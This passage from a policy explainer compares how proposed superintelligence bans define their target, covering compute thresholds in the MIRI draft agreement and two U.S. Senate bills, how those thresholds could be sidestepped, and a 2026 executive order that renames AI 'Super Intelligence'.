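Of the systems in the earlier table, only the last could meet the Statement's description. The fourth, which is slightly better than people in 60 domains and worse in 40, falls well short. Someone could therefore sign the Statement and, without contradiction, oppose a bill that bans the fourth system, so a signature is weak evidence of support for such a bill.

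"All humans" could still mean each person separately or everyone working together. This ambiguity is acceptable in a public statement because the statement carries no criminal penalties, and people who disagree about the exact threshold can still sign it. A legislator who used the phrase in a criminal law would have to specify which meaning applies.

None of the four texts specifies the test conditions, so two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

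### Why drafters turn to computing limits

A ban on developing superintelligence has to tell developers what to avoid before they build it. They can't run a comparison with humans on a system that doesn't exist, and by the time they can run one, they may already have broken the law. They do know roughly how much computing a training run will take. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

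C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

An inspector can check this figure against the number of chips and how long they ran, without deciding what intelligence is.

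| Text | Threshold | Consequence | The example model, at 1.2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | Training prohibited | Prohibited |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10^25 | Pause, then federal approval | Paused |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 10^26 | Compulsory testing program | Not covered |

The strictest limit comes from the draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller runs from 10^22 upward. The draft defines superintelligence roughly as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it also treats unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence,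 so an inspector doesn't have to show that a system is smarter than anyone. This is especially useful in a treaty, because rival governments can count chips but would have good reason to dispute the results of an intelligence test.

Computing is only a proxy for ability, and better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 4 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement halves every year. In two years, training an equally dangerous system would take 10^26 operations, which is not above Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold, so the law would not cover it.

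The drafters deal with this in different ways. MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard. Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The bill also calls for a plan from the Secretary that accounts for improvements in algorithms. Leaving the change to Congress gives elected legislators more control, but they might take longer to agree than developers take to halve the requirement.

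A training limit also doesn't count computation used after training, even though a developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running thousands of copies. Developers can also stop just short of the limit. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations is almost as large as one of 10^25, but only the larger run falls under the Sanders and Casar pause.

The pause would also apply to harmless models that nobody would call superintelligent, such as one that only predicts the weather, if their developers used enough computing to train them. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause small medical models, but large ones could have to wait until the department had its staff and rules.

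These errors do less damage when the threshold only decides which systems to examine further. If Hawley and Blumenthal's limit covers a weather model, its developer has to take part in an unnecessary testing program, whereas under MIRI's limit nobody could build the model without special permission. Using a low computing limit to decide what to test, then banning systems based on the results, would lead to fewer mistakes than using either a computing limit or a capability test alone. But somebody would still have to decide which results justify a ban, and a developer might have built the dangerous system before the tests began.

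### Executive Order 14434

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order applies to official letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, but agencies don't have to rewrite old ones. Its full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

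The order defines Super Intelligence using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and Hawley and Blumenthal define ordinary AI in very similar words. It doesn't require a system to be better than anyone at anything, so a program that recommends films can qualify as Super Intelligence even if its recommendations are worse than a person's.

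All five parts of the comparison are therefore gone. The order's opening section does say that current technology far exceeds what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was new, but that compares machines with old expectations, not with humans. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a White House fact sheet in which the administration argues that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of today's systems. The name applies equally to the strongest and weakest of those systems, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

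The word "superintelligence" had already caused confusion a week before the order. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", in a speech that also announced the change of name. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports the speech and Casar's reply the next day, in which he warned that superintelligence could kill countless people and complained that Trump wanted to encourage it. Trump was apparently using the word for AI in general, and Casar for AI that surpasses people. They disagree about regulation, but this exchange made it look as if Trump had endorsed what the bill would ban.

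An agency commenting on that bill now has to use "Super Intelligence" for a film recommender and "artificial superintelligence" for the system that Congress might prohibit. A reader who knows only the order could mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI.

The legal effect has been small so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. But the order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities in its opening section. The adviser has to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing legal definition of AI.

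The deadline was November 28. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and no version appears to have become public by early December. On the deadline, Trump wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Paul Atkins, would shortly make the term compulsory. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he didn't explain who would have to use it or how.

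Only Congress can change the statutory definition. Giving the present meaning a new name would not change which systems the laws cover. But if Congress replaced that meaning with a comparison to humans, such as AI that outperforms experts in most fields, laws that rely on the definition would stop covering most of the software they cover now. For example, a rule about AI that sorts job applications might no longer apply to a program that sorts them worse than a person would.
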